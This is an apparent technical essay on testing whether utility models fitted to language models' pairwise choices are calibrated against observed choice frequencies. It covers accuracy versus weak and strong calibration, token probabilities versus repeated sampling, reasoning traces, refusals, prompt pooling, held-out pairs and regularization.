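# Calibration of Predicted Choice Probabilities Against Language Model Sampling Frequencies

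## What a utility model predicts, and when its predictions are calibrated

Predicted probabilities are calibrated when they match observed frequencies. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 80% of the days for which she gave an 80% chance of rain. To study what language models appear to prefer, researchers ask a language model to choose between pairs of options, then fit a statistical model to the answers, which gives a predicted probability for every pair. Those predictions are calibrated if they match how often the language model picks each option. Some researchers have used such fits to argue that language models have values of their own, which others dispute. Several studies have checked only whether the fit identifies the option the language model picks more often in each pair.

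### One question, asked many times

The data come from forced-choice questions. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave a language model two short descriptions of the world, labelled Option A and Option B, asked which it would prefer, and required a reply of only "A" or "B". One description might be "You receive a kayak" and the other "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". Language models generate answers by random sampling, so the same question can produce an A one time and a B the next. The choice frequency is the share of answers, over many repetitions of the question, in which the language model picks a given option. This frequency also depends on the details of the sampling.

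A utility model summarizes these frequencies by giving each option a single number, its utility, and predicts choices from the differences between utilities. For example, 500 options form 124,750 pairs, but a utility model covers them all with 500 utilities, plus perhaps 500 more numbers for how much each utility varies. It therefore also gives a probability for pairs that the language model was never asked about.

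Mazeika and colleagues used a Thurstonian model, a type that goes back to L. L. Thurstone's 1927 paper on comparative judgement. In this model an option has no fixed utility. Each time the question comes up, every option's utility is a fresh draw from a normal distribution (a bell curve), and the option with the higher draw wins. Option x has mean utility μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x). The difference between two independent normal draws is itself normal, with mean μ(x) − μ(y) and variance σ²(x) + σ²(y), and x wins whenever that difference is above zero. This gives

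P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

The numerator is the difference between the two options' mean utilities, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that difference across draws. Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, turns the ratio into a probability. Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(2) is about 0.98. If the means are one unit apart, the model predicts that the option with the higher mean is chosen 99% of the time when both options have a standard deviation of 0.3, and 64% of the time when both have a standard deviation of 2. Some researchers fix the standard deviations instead of estimating them. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes a fit with every standard deviation set to 1, so a gap of one unit always gives a probability of 0.76.

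The main alternative is the logistic model, also called Bradley–Terry:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(x) − u(y)))

Here u(x) and u(y) are single numbers with no spread, and the difference between them is the log-odds of the choice. Equal utilities therefore give even odds, and each extra unit of difference multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7. A predicted probability of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, corresponds to a difference of about 1.39.

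*Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (Vojnović and Yun, 2017) treats the two formulas as cases of one scheme, in which every option has a fixed strength plus random noise and the highest total wins. Normal noise leads to Φ. Noise from a double-exponential distribution, a lopsided bell with a longer tail on one side, leads to the logistic curve. Both formulas depend only on differences in utility, so adding the same amount to every utility changes no prediction. They differ in the link function, the curve that turns a difference in utility into a predicted probability. Suitably scaled, the two curves are hard to tell apart in the middle of the range but differ at the ends. If both are scaled so that some gap in utility gives a probability of 0.8, tripling that gap leaves the weaker option about 1 chance in 65 under the logistic curve and about 1 in 170 under the normal curve.

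### Accuracy on held-out pairs

In February 2025, Mazeika and colleagues applied the Thurstonian model at a scale that later studies have followed. They wrote 500 outcomes, ranging from gifts of money to asteroid impacts, and collected choices from 23 language models, 18 open-source and 5 proprietary. According to the NeurIPS 2025 version of the paper, they fitted each utility model to 8,965 pairs, about 7% of all possible pairs, with 20 answers per pair, ten for each order of the two outcomes. From these answers they estimated 1,000 parameters, a mean and a variance for each outcome.

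Mazeika and colleagues judged the fit by its accuracy on held-out pairs, which were not used in the fitting. For each pair, they converted the utility model's predicted probability of choosing x into a hard choice, x if it was above one half and y if below. They did the same with the language model's choice frequency and counted how often the two choices agreed. Accuracy was 92.0% for GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, and 50.3% for an artificial chooser that answered at random. More capable language models tended to have higher accuracy, with a correlation of 0.76 between accuracy and scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. They concluded that the choices of larger language models more closely resemble those of an agent with a well-defined utility function.

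Preferences among 500 unrelated outcomes need not fit a single order, but an order estimated from 7% of the pairs correctly predicted 92% of new ones, so it has captured something real about the answers. Later papers use the same measure. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) checks held-out accuracy before its main experiments, and all 28 of its fits pass the threshold of 0.85. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) reports 102,960 answers, ten for each of the 10,296 pairs among 144 scenarios, and also assesses fit by agreement after a cut at one half. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) instead holds out whole pairs and scores the predicted probabilities themselves by their squared distance from the language models' choices.

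### What the cut at one half discards

If a language model picks x over y 80% of the time, one fitted utility model might give x a probability of 0.55 and another might give it 0.99. Both get full marks for accuracy because both favor x. But over 20 answers, the first fit predicts nine choices of y and the second predicts almost none, while the actual number is around four. The first fit is underconfident for this pair because its prediction is closer to one half than the choice frequency is, and the second is overconfident because its prediction is further from one half.

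This can happen to every pair at once. In the logistic model, multiplying all the utilities by 23 turns each prediction of 0.55 into one of 0.99 but changes no predicted winner, so held-out accuracy stays the same. In the Thurstonian model, whether a prediction falls above or below one half depends only on which mean is higher, so once the means are fixed, the variances have no effect on accuracy. Mazeika and colleagues fitted 1,000 parameters to each language model, and the 500 that are variances could take any positive values without changing the headline accuracy.

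Accuracy can also score a close prediction below a poor one. If a fit gives x a probability of 0.49 and the language model picks x 52% of the time, the prediction is off by only 0.03 but scores zero. A fit that gives 0.51 to an option the language model always picks scores one, despite being off by 0.49.

How much this matters depends on how the utilities are used. Accuracy is a sensible measure for a ranking. But Mazeika and colleagues also ask whether a language model's utility for a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, equals the average of its utilities for the prizes. The answer depends on the spacing between utilities, which their order alone does not determine. In these fits, the evidence about spacing comes from how lopsided the choices are, and the cut at one half removes that evidence from the test.

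The NeurIPS version also reports that GPT-4o had an average confidence of 90.3%, very near its accuracy of 92.0%. Average confidence here means the share of answers that went to the more popular option of a pair, averaged over pairs. It describes the language model's own choices and contains no prediction by the utility model, so comparing it with accuracy doesn't test the utility model's calibration, even though machine-learning researchers commonly use that comparison to test a classifier's. The random chooser's average confidence was 58.7%, about what coin tossing would produce, since 20 tosses of a fair coin give the more common face 58.8% of the time on average.

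Using the utility model's own confidence would not fix the comparison. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows why. It uses roughly 1,500 pairs of sentences, each with 100 human judgements of how the two sentences are related, to construct an "oracle" whose predicted probabilities are the observed shares of those judgements. No classifier could do better. The oracle's top prediction always matches the majority judgement, so its accuracy is 100%, but its confidence is lower because people disagree. The standard measure, which compares confidence with accuracy, therefore gives it a calibration error of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, a trained classifier. Likewise, a utility model that reproduced each of GPT-4o's choice frequencies would have perfect accuracy and confidence of about 90%, so the measure would report an error of ten percentage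 points even though the predicted probabilities were correct. Predicted probabilities therefore have to be compared directly with choice frequencies.

### Weak and strong calibration

A utility model's predicted probabilities can match a language model's choice frequencies over groups of comparisons or for each comparison individually. Here p(x, y) is the predicted probability that the language model picks x over y, and f(x, y) is the frequency with which it does.

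A fit is calibrated in the weak sense if, for every value q, the pairs with p(x, y) = q have an average choice frequency of q. For example, among the pairs given 0.8, the language model picks the first option 80% of the time on average. A fit is calibrated in the strong sense if p(x, y) = f(x, y) for every pair. Strong calibration implies weak calibration, but a fit can easily be calibrated only in the weak sense. Suppose ten pairs receive a prediction of 0.8. The language model picks the first option every time in five of them and 60% of the time in the other five. The average is 0.8, so the group satisfies the weak condition, even though the prediction is wrong by 0.2 for every pair.

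Suppose the language model always picks the first option in eight of the ten pairs and never picks it in the other two. The average is again 0.8, but the predicted probability now measures only the utility model's uncertainty about which option will be chosen, because the language model's choices within each pair don't vary. Under the formulas above, the probability describes variation within a pair. In the Thurstonian model, 0.8 means that utilities vary from draw to draw so that the first option in that pair would be chosen 80% of the time under repeated sampling. Testing the model as written therefore means checking calibration in the strong sense.

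Many forecasts can't be tested this way. Tomorrow happens only once, so a forecast of an 80% chance of rain can't be compared with a frequency of rain tomorrow. The forecaster can only check how often it rained across all the days she gave 80%, which is the weak test. The same problem arises with individual patients in medicine. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* defines calibration as the weak condition given here, which medical statisticians call "moderate" (their "weak" calibration is a looser requirement). On the strong condition, Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016) write in the title of their abstract in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers* that "strong calibration occurs only in utopia".

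Unlike a person, a language model can be asked the same question from the same starting point, with no memory of earlier answers, as often as the budget allows. Each pair then has its own frequency f(x, y), and the error of each prediction p(x, y) is its distance from that frequency. The frequency is still only an estimate of the true probability. If the true probability is 0.8, a frequency based on 20 answers will typically miss it by about 0.09, so a small discrepancy in a single pair doesn't show that the prediction is wrong.

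Baan and colleagues had repeated human judgements for every item, and found that whether a classifier appears calibrated can depend on the test. They rescaled all of RoBERTa's scores by one constant, a common correction for overconfidence. The pooled calibration error fell from 0.14 to 0.03, which made the classifier look almost calibrated. But the distance between its predictions and the human frequencies on each item fell only from 0.26 to 0.22 on average, and fewer items than before had predictions that matched closely. Their pooled measure used majority labels, so it is not quite the weak test defined here, but in both, errors in opposite directions can cancel within a group.

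A second limitation of weak calibration is that a fit can achieve it without using any data. Suppose every option has the same utility, so both formulas predict 0.5 for every pair. Since the order in which a pair is written is arbitrary, we can count each pair in both directions, once as x over y and once as y over x. The frequencies f(x, y) and f(y, x) add up to one, so their average is 0.5, and so is the average over any collection of pairs counted this way. This average equals the fit's only prediction, so the fit is perfectly calibrated in the weak sense for any language model and any set of options.

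A fit that predicts one half for every pair contains no information about what the language model prefers. It fails the strong test for GPT-4o, whose average confidence of 90.3% means that its choice frequencies lie on average 40 percentage points from one half. It also does poorly under scoring rules such as the Brier score, which penalize each prediction for its distance from the answers. For a random chooser, however, one half is the correct prediction for every pair, so a fit can be calibrated in the strong sense with an accuracy of only 50%.

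## Measuring how often the language model chooses each option

To check calibration, researchers need a choice frequency for every pair of options they test. They can ask the language model the same question many times and count the answers, or ask once and read the probabilities it samples its answer from. Where it works, reading the probabilities takes less compute and is more precise. But some companies don't release these probabilities, and researchers can learn little from them about a language model that reasons before it answers.

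### Counting repeated answers

Suppose a language model picks x over y with true probability f, and each query opens a fresh conversation, so the answers are independent. The number of times x wins in n answers then follows a binomial distribution, and the observed share has a standard error of

√( f(1 − f) / n )

If a language model's true probability of choosing x is 0.8, an estimate from ten samples has a standard error of 0.13, and an estimate from a hundred has a standard error of 0.04. Halving the error takes four times as many samples. With ten samples, the model will choose x six times or fewer in about 12% of runs and all ten times in about 11%.

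Since the true probability is unknown, researchers usually put the observed share into the formula. That fails when the answers are unanimous, because ten wins out of ten give a standard error of zero. A better method is to find the lowest true probability, f, that would produce ten straight wins at least 5% of the time. Solving f¹⁰ = 0.05 gives 0.74, which is the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound.

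| Answers per pair | Standard error at 0.5 | Standard error at 0.8 | Standard error at 0.95 | Lowest rate compatible with a unanimous result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| 400 | 0.025 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.993 |

Unanimous results are common. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Daniel Autenrieth found that GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, gave the same answer all ten times for 74% of the pairs of teaching scenarios. For any one of those pairs, predicted probabilities of 0.8 and 0.999 both fit the data, even though they correspond to utility gaps of 1.4 and 6.9 in the logistic model. A group of pairs is more informative because, if the true probability were 0.8 in every pair, only about 11% of them would show ten wins for x.

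Autenrieth asked five of the ten questions with the two scenarios in one order and five with the order reversed. This can only lower the error relative to the binomial figure. For instance, a language model that always picked the first option shown would give each scenario exactly five wins out of ten every time.

### Reading the probabilities of the answer labels

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, with each token's probability proportional to e^z. At a temperature of 1, the sampling program draws the next token from exactly these probabilities. If the whole reply is "A" or "B", the frequency of each option approaches its token's probability as the number of queries grows.

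In practice, the researcher reads the probabilities of the two labels at the position where the answer begins. Providers usually report logarithms, which have to be exponentiated first. The two probabilities rarely add up to one, because other tokens get some probability too, so the researcher divides by their sum:

f = P(A) / ( P(A) + P(B) )

If "A" has a probability of 0.72 and "B" has 0.18, the choice frequency for A is 0.72/0.90, or 0.8. The remaining 0.10 is the probability that the reply starts some other way. The log-odds of A over B are the difference between their log probabilities, about 1.39.

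This removes sampling noise for a fixed prompt. One query gives the quantity that 100 samples would estimate to within about 0.04. But the probability applies only to that exact wording and order of options, and probabilities from different prompts may be inconsistent. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, used language models to judge which of two texts was better and found that the resulting probabilities often violated the rules that a logistic model imposes. The probabilities of i over j and j over i often didn't add up to one, which they corrected by averaging the two orders. Some judges also preferred i to j, j to k and k to i. They report that with such inconsistent judges, a ranking fitted only to which text was preferred can do better than one fitted to the probabilities. A calibration check can't ignore the size of the probabilities in this way, because it tests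 whether they are accurate.

*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025), which collected yes/no answers, notes that some vocabularies contain several variants of the same answer, for example with and without a leading space. The probabilities of these variants have to be added together. OpenAI's interface returned only the 20 most likely tokens for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so a very unlikely option may have no reported probability. Its probability is then at most the lowest one on the list. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) avoids this problem by restricting the vocabulary to the permitted answers, which is possible when researchers control how the language model generates text.

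Some providers don't offer token probabilities. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning with fables, could obtain them for GPT-4o but not for Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5 or the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. When token probabilities are unavailable, researchers have to sample answers and count how often the model chooses each option.

### When the first token is not the answer

The token probabilities at the start of a reply measure a language model's choice only if the reply starts with that choice. If the model instead begins with "Sure" or "As an AI", the probabilities of "A" and "B" at that position are weak evidence of which option it will name.

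Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the most probable label at the first token differs from the choice stated in the full reply. They put 414 opinion-survey questions to six language models and shuffled the answer options ten times. The label and the stated choice differed in 66.2% of cases for Llama2-7b-Chat, a small model from Meta, and in 13.3% for the version with ten times as many parameters. Refusals caused much of the mismatch, but far from all of it. Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch for five of the six but did not eliminate it.

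For most models, adding an example of the required format to the prompt made the first-token method match the full replies less well. When the prompt contained a sample question ending in "Answer: C", the method selected C for about 85% of the survey questions put to the largest Llama model, compared with 32% under the strictest instruction without an example. The full replies were spread much more evenly over the options, so the example had mainly shifted the token probabilities. Similarly, *Look at the Text* (2024) found that scoring the written answer to exam questions generally gave higher accuracy than scoring the first token.

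These language models are old, and newer tests with a strict format find much closer agreement. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) had four small open models answer survey questions in the role of people from 59 countries. The prompt included three worked examples, such as "What is 1+1?", with the correct answer under varying letters, and required a single letter in reply. The study compared the first-token probabilities with 100 sampled answers per prompt at a temperature of 1. The mean similarity was 0.980 and the median 0.996, where 1 means identical distributions, and the lowest average for any model was 0.960. Sampling noise in the 100 answers accounts for some of the remaining gap. The study limits its conclusion to questionnaires with fixed options, a format shared by the forced-choice questions used to fit utility models.

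Dividing each option's probability by the total for all the options can hide errors that matter for calibration. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues trained language models on invented documents and then asked whether various people, companies and objects were real or fictional, using seven wordings of the question. With four of the wordings for Qwen3-14B and five for Llama-3.3-70B, the two expected answers together typically had less than 5% of the probability. Dividing one answer's probability by the sum of both still produced a figure between 0 and 1, even though the language model would rarely give either answer.

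The researchers therefore sampled eight replies to each question and had another language model classify them. Across 72 group averages, the sampled results had a correlation of 0.974 with those from token probabilities, but the levels often differed. For well-known fictional characters and things, token probabilities implied that one set of retrained Qwen models gave them a 53% chance of being real, while the sampled replies implied 30%. Correlation can stay high despite such a shift, so a calibration check has to compare the levels too. The low probability of the expected answers may not be the only cause of the difference, because the researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.8, adjusted the token figures for the length of each answer, and dropped unclear replies. The comparison covered only these questions about reality, not the preference questions in the same paper.

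Before relying on token probabilities, researchers should sample full replies for some of their own pairs and compare how often each option is chosen with those probabilities. They should also record the combined probability of the two labels. If it is close to one, dividing each label's probability by the sum changes little.

### Language models that reason before answering

Many recent language models write out a chain of reasoning, called a trace, before they give an answer. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) describes this as two successive distributions, one over traces given the question and one over answers given the question and the completed trace. The overall probability of choosing A follows by adding up over all possible traces:

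P(A | question) = Σ P(trace | question) × P(A | question, trace)

By the end of a trace, the answer is usually settled, so the second factor is close to zero or one. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that process both images and text. Each model reasoned and answered, then did so again with its earlier output still in view. After a single round, the probability of the answer was almost one. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found the same problem in language models that wrote a justification before a verdict. The justification had already determined the verdict, so the probability of the verdict token carried no information about how close the decision had been.

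Suppose a language model chooses x after reasoning in 80% of traces and y in the rest. After any one trace, the token probability of x will be close to 1 or 0, and almost never 0.8. Reading that probability therefore gives the researcher little more information than recording the answer. The choice frequency comes from variation between traces, so the researcher has to sample whole traces to measure it.

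Averaging the final token probabilities over many traces is never noisier than counting answers, but the gain is small. For example, if every trace ends with a probability of 0.99 or 0.01 for x and the overall frequency is 0.8, averaging over ten traces lowers the standard error only from 0.126 to 0.123. The study of commonsense knowledge likewise used repeated sampling for GPT-5, but used token probabilities for GPT-4.

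Researchers can sometimes switch reasoning off and read the answer label directly. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) offers some support for this when the probabilities matter. It scored texts by averaging all possible grades, weighted by their probabilities, and accuracy was higher without written reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons. But a language model may choose differently when it answers immediately than when it reasons first. Even if a utility model fitted to immediate answers is calibrated for those answers, it may not be calibrated for answers given after reasoning.

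### Refusals and unclear answers

A language model may decline to choose, name both options or reply in a form that the counting program can't read. Suppose that 100 queries produce 60 answers for x, 15 for y and 25 refusals. Discarding the refusals gives x a frequency of 0.80. Counting each refusal as half an answer for each option gives 0.725, and dividing the 60 answers for x by all 100 queries gives 0.60.

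Both kinds of utility model allow only two outcomes, x or y, so they predict the first figure, which is the frequency of x among replies that choose either option. Dividing token probabilities by their sum likewise drops any probability that falls on other replies. Excluding those replies leaves a smaller sample, here 75 usable answers, and raises the standard error from 0.040 to 0.046.

Discarding refusals can also mislead if they are more common for some options than for others. Nutter and colleagues compared two ways of training Llama-3.3-70B by how far each led the model to treat made-up things as real. The classifier could classify only 32% of replies from one version and 71% from the other. The versions differed by 59.7 percentage points when unclear replies were discarded, 43.9 points when each counted as a denial, and 24.6 points when each counted as half. Nutter and colleagues point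 out that the direction never changed, which was enough for their comparison. But a frequency that can shift this much is a poor standard for a calibration check.

Part of the loss may come from errors in extracting choices from the replies rather than from the language model. Wang and colleagues tested several ways to extract a choice from free text. Simple string matching was right in 55% of cases, while a small language model they trained on hand-labelled replies was right in 99%. Asking for only "A" or "B" makes extraction easier, but researchers should still read a sample of the replies that their program rejects. They should also report the refusal rate for each pair and recompute the calibration results with each refusal counted as half a choice for each option. If this changes the conclusion, the data are not enough to support it.

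### Pooling over prompt wordings

Researchers often ask the same question in several wordings and average the results, so that no single phrasing determines the answer. The average is the choice frequency for a mixture of prompts, which may differ from the frequency for any one of them.

*Representational Equality* reports an example in which Qwen2.5-72B answered as a person from Jordan and chose between freedom and security. Asked in English, it gave freedom a probability of 100%. Asked in Arabic, it gave security 79.2%. Averaging the two languages equally would put security at 39.6%, a mild preference for freedom that the language model showed in neither language. Translation changes a prompt more than rewording does, but the arithmetic is the same. Averaging the two orders of a pair also pools results from different prompts, though these differ only in which option comes first.

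Pooling affects the utilities too, because the link function is curved. Suppose a language model picks x 95% of the time under one wording and 65% under another. The pooled frequency is 0.80, which corresponds to a utility gap of 1.39 in the logistic model. Fitting the wordings separately gives gaps of 2.94 and 0.62. These average 1.78, which corresponds to a probability of 0.86. So a utility model fitted to pooled answers has smaller gaps than the average of the separate fits. It may be perfectly calibrated for the mixture but wrong by 0.15 for each wording.

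Pooling can still be reasonable if people will word a question in many ways, because the pooled frequency may then be the one that matters. But the predictions and the frequencies must cover the same wordings in the same proportions. Keeping the results for each wording separate until the end also lets researchers see whether a pooled value near one half comes from a nearly even split on each wording or from wordings that favor opposite options.

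### Two protocols compared

Autenrieth wrote 144 scenarios in German, with a positive, a neutral and a negative version of each of 48 educational principles. He presented all 10,296 pairs to GPT-5.1 ten times each, covering both orders, at a temperature of 1. This method doesn't require access to token probabilities, but the frequencies are imprecise. With ten samples per pair, each frequency can only be a multiple of 0.1 and has a standard error of up to 0.16.

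Nutter and colleagues used 500 items and made 12,500 comparisons, covering at most about a tenth of the possible pairs. In each of five rounds, they compared every item with five others, chosen adaptively. For each comparison, they randomized the order of the two items, read the probabilities of the answer labels, and renormalized them to sum to one. This takes about an eighth as many queries as Autenrieth's design and leaves no sampling noise.

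A single reading of the probability still leaves uncertainty about the effect of order. If the language model picks x with probability 0.95 when x comes first and 0.65 when it comes second, the average over both orders is 0.80. A single reading gives either 0.95 or 0.65, so it is off by 0.15, which is no better than an estimate from ten sampled answers. Over many comparisons, these errors tend to cancel in the fitted utilities, and Nutter and colleagues needed only those utilities to measure how decisive the preferences were. For checking the predicted probability of an individual pair, a second query with the order reversed would be worthwhile.

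### More pairs or more samples per pair

With a fixed number of queries, N, testing more pairs means fewer answers for each. The best division depends on what the answers are for, and a short calculation gives a guide. Take a group of pairs for which the utility model predicts 0.8. Let τ (tau) be the standard deviation of the true choice frequencies around their average, which is the typical misfit of a single pair if the group is right on average. With n answers per pair there are N/n pairs, and the average choice frequency of the group has a variance of

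( τ² + 0.16/n ) × n/N = ( nτ² + 0.16 ) / N

The standard error is smallest when n is 1, so researchers who want to learn whether predictions are right on average (weak calibration) should ask about as many pairs as possible. A few repeats per pair increase the standard error only modestly. If τ is 0.1 and N is 10,000, it is 0.004 with one answer per pair, 0.005 with ten and 0.011 with a hundred.

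Strong calibration concerns τ, the typical misfit, which can't be estimated from one answer per pair. Single answers look the same whether every pair has a true frequency of 0.8 or x always wins in 80% of the pairs and never in the rest, but repeated answers distinguish the two cases. On a rough normal approximation, the estimate of τ² is most precise when n, the number of answers per pair, is about 0.16/τ². The sampling error of each frequency then equals τ. This gives 16 answers per pair for a misfit of 0.1 and 64 for a misfit of 0.05. Smaller misfits matter near the ends of the scale, and detecting one of 0.02 around a frequency of 0.98 takes about 49 answers per pair.

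By this standard, Autenrieth's ten answers per pair and the 20 used by Mazeika and colleagues are reasonable for finding misfits of 0.1 or more, but too few for much smaller ones. Fitting usually needs fewer answers per pair, because more answers about one pair only refine the estimate of the difference between its two options, including any quirk of that pair, while new pairs connect each option to more of the others.

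A researcher with 20,000 queries and 500 options might therefore use 12,000 queries for fitting, asking about 6,000 pairs once in each order, and the other 8,000 for 500 held-out pairs, asking about each pair eight times in each order. If valid token probabilities are available, one query in each order replaces all eight, and the researcher can use the freed queries to test more pairs and more wordings.

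## Fitting the utility model and holding out pairs for the test

After collecting the language model's answers, the researcher uses some pairs to estimate the utilities and holds out the rest to test the predictions. Several ordinary decisions in this process can make the predicted probabilities too extreme or too close to 50%, even if the language model's choices follow a utility model exactly. Anyone who finds a misfit therefore has to rule out the fitting procedure as the cause before attributing the misfit to the language model.

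### How the fit works

Fitting is a search for the utilities whose predicted probabilities come closest to the choice frequencies. *How AI Systems Think About Education* describes it as minimizing the discrepancy between the two. The usual measure of that discrepancy is cross-entropy:

L = − Σ n(x, y) [ f(x, y) log p(x, y) + (1 − f(x, y)) log(1 − p(x, y)) ]

Here n(x, y) is the number of answers for a pair, and the sum runs over all pairs in the fit. If the frequencies come from token probabilities, every pair gets the same weight. For a single pair, the loss is smallest when the prediction equals the frequency. If the language model picks x 80% of the time, a prediction of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.50 per answer, a prediction of 0.55 gives 0.64, and a prediction of 0.99 gives 0.93.

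Minimizing cross-entropy is the same as maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the utilities that make the collected answers most probable. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) notes that this method works for both the logistic and Thurstonian models. If the standard deviations are fixed, the loss has only one minimum, up to adding the same constant to every utility. If the standard deviations are fitted too, the loss may have several minima, so runs from different starting points can end with different utilities.

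Suppose a language model picks x over y in 80% of answers, y over z in 70% and x over z in 85%, with equally many answers for each pair. In the logistic model, the first two frequencies require utility gaps of 1.39 and 0.85. Together these put x ahead of z by 2.23, which corresponds to a probability of 0.90 rather than 0.85, so no three utilities match all the frequencies. The fitting program starts with equal utilities, which predict 0.5 for every pair, then repeatedly raises the utility of any option that won more often than predicted and lowers the utility of any that won less often. It ends with gaps of 1.23 and 0.73 and predictions of 0.774, 0.674 and 0.876.

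At that point each option's predicted wins equal its actual wins. For x, the predicted 0.774 and 0.876 add up to 1.65, as do the observed 0.80 and 0.85. Multiplying all the utilities by a constant can't reduce the loss either, so the calibration slope, the factor by which predicted log-odds must be multiplied to match observed log-odds, is exactly 1 on the pairs used for fitting. This holds for any logistic fit that has reached its minimum without a penalty, however badly it predicts other pairs. Checking calibration on the fitting data therefore can't reveal general overconfidence.

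### What fixes the scale

The choice data don't determine the zero point or the unit of Thurstonian utilities. Adding a constant to every mean changes no prediction, so Vojnović and Yun require the utilities to sum to zero. Multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same constant also changes no prediction, because it scales the numerator and denominator of the formula equally, so the researcher has to choose a unit.

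With every standard deviation set to 1, as in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, the formula becomes

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √2 )

The size of the gaps now shows how decisive the language model is. If two language models both prefer x to y, but one picks x 76% of the time and the other 98%, the fitted gap is 1.0 for the first and 2.9 for the second. The paper uses such fits to score decisiveness from 0, for a language model that is ambivalent on average, to 1, for one that always picks the item with the higher utility. The logistic formula has a built-in unit, since each one-unit increase in the gap multiplies the odds by e.

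A researcher can instead standardize the means and leave the standard deviations free, so that the standard deviations reflect how decisive the language model is. Mazeika and colleagues report fitted mean utilities from about −3 to 3. Without the standard deviations, that range doesn't show whether a language model chooses almost deterministically or almost at random.

Their robustness checks have the same limitation. They changed the language, grammar, framing and labels of the questions, then correlated the resulting mean utilities. The correlations were high, which supports the claim that the utilities keep their relative positions. But doubling one set of utilities doesn't change a correlation, so a language model could become much more or less decisive under a new wording and the correlation would still be high.

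### Why whole pairs have to be held out

A pair provides a fair test only if the fit used no answers about it, in either order or in any wording. Suppose a researcher collects 20 answers per pair, fits the utilities to ten and tests the predictions on the other ten. Any peculiarity of a pair, such as a phrase that makes one option look better beside the other, affects both halves. The fit has already adjusted the utilities for that peculiarity, so some of the accuracy on the second ten answers comes from having fitted the same pair.

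In the three-option example, the fit that included the pair x and z predicted 0.876 for it, which is 0.026 from the actual frequency of 0.85. If the researcher leaves out that pair and fits only the other two, the prediction is 0.903 and the error doubles to 0.053. The second error is the relevant one, because a utility model is supposed to predict the choice between x and z from how each compares with other options.

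The problem is severe when each option appears in only a few pairs. Mazeika and colleagues start with 500 random pairs in which each of the 500 outcomes appears twice. Even without the variances, 500 means have 499 free differences, so a utility model fitted to these pairs alone could match nearly any set of frequencies. It would look almost perfectly calibrated on new answers about the same pairs, whether or not the language model had stable preferences. A utility model fitted to their full set of 8,965 pairs is much less able to match arbitrary frequencies, and they evaluate the fit on separate pairs anyway.

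*brief explorations in llm value rankings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, fits logistic models to contests between values and checks them with 50 random splits, each using 90% of the data for fitting and 10% for testing. Repeating the split shows how much the result depends on which data happen to be in the test. But if several questions set the same two values against each other, a random split of the questions can put some in the fitting data and others in the test. Grouping the questions by pair and then splitting the groups avoids this mistake. Chawla and colleagues add up all answers about a pair, across both orders and all wordings, in one table of wins, so removing a pair from the table removes all the language model's answers about it.

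Researchers who tune the fit, for instance by trying several penalties, need an additional set of pairs for tuning. If they choose the setting that does best on the test pairs, the fit depends on those pairs.

### Options that win every comparison

If one option wins every answer in every comparison used for fitting, raising its utility always brings the predictions closer to the observed frequency of 1, so the loss keeps falling and has no minimum at any finite utility. Lowering the utility of an option that always loses also keeps reducing the loss. If the members of a group always beat the options outside it, so does widening the gap between the two groups.

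A program still returns a finite number, which depends on when the program stops. If an option has won every answer against an opponent whose utility is fixed at zero, ordinary gradient descent with a step size of 1 gives a predicted probability of about 0.99 after 100 steps and 0.999 after 1,000, even though the extra steps add no evidence about the language model. This problem can easily arise with a decisive language model, because options at the top or bottom of the ranking may win or lose every answer.

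The standard remedy is to add a penalty for large utilities to the loss, usually a constant times the sum of their squares. This squared penalty is equivalent to assuming in advance that utilities come from a normal distribution centered on zero. In *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) recommend such assumptions when comparisons are few or unevenly spread over the options.

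The penalty makes every utility finite but pulls the predictions towards one half. If the option above has won all 20 answers, assuming that utilities have a standard deviation of 3 gives a prediction of 0.98, while assuming a standard deviation of 1 gives 0.89. Both are compatible with the data, since even a true rate of 0.86 produces 20 straight wins about 5% of the time. The whole fit is underconfident if the penalty is too strong and overconfident if it is too weak. Researchers can try several strengths and keep the one with the lowest cross-entropy on the pairs reserved for tuning.

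In a Thurstonian model, a penalty on the means has no effect unless the researcher fixes the scale. If the standard deviations are free, the program can shrink all the means and standard deviations by the same factor, which makes the penalty arbitrarily small without changing any prediction.

### Few comparisons and free variances

Errors in the utilities also tend to make a fit overconfident. Many of the large estimated gaps between options are large partly because of error. Suppose the true log-odds vary across pairs with a standard deviation of 2, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. When the fit predicts 0.95 for an option, the language model picks it only about 89% of the time on average. Predictions below one half are too low for the same reason.

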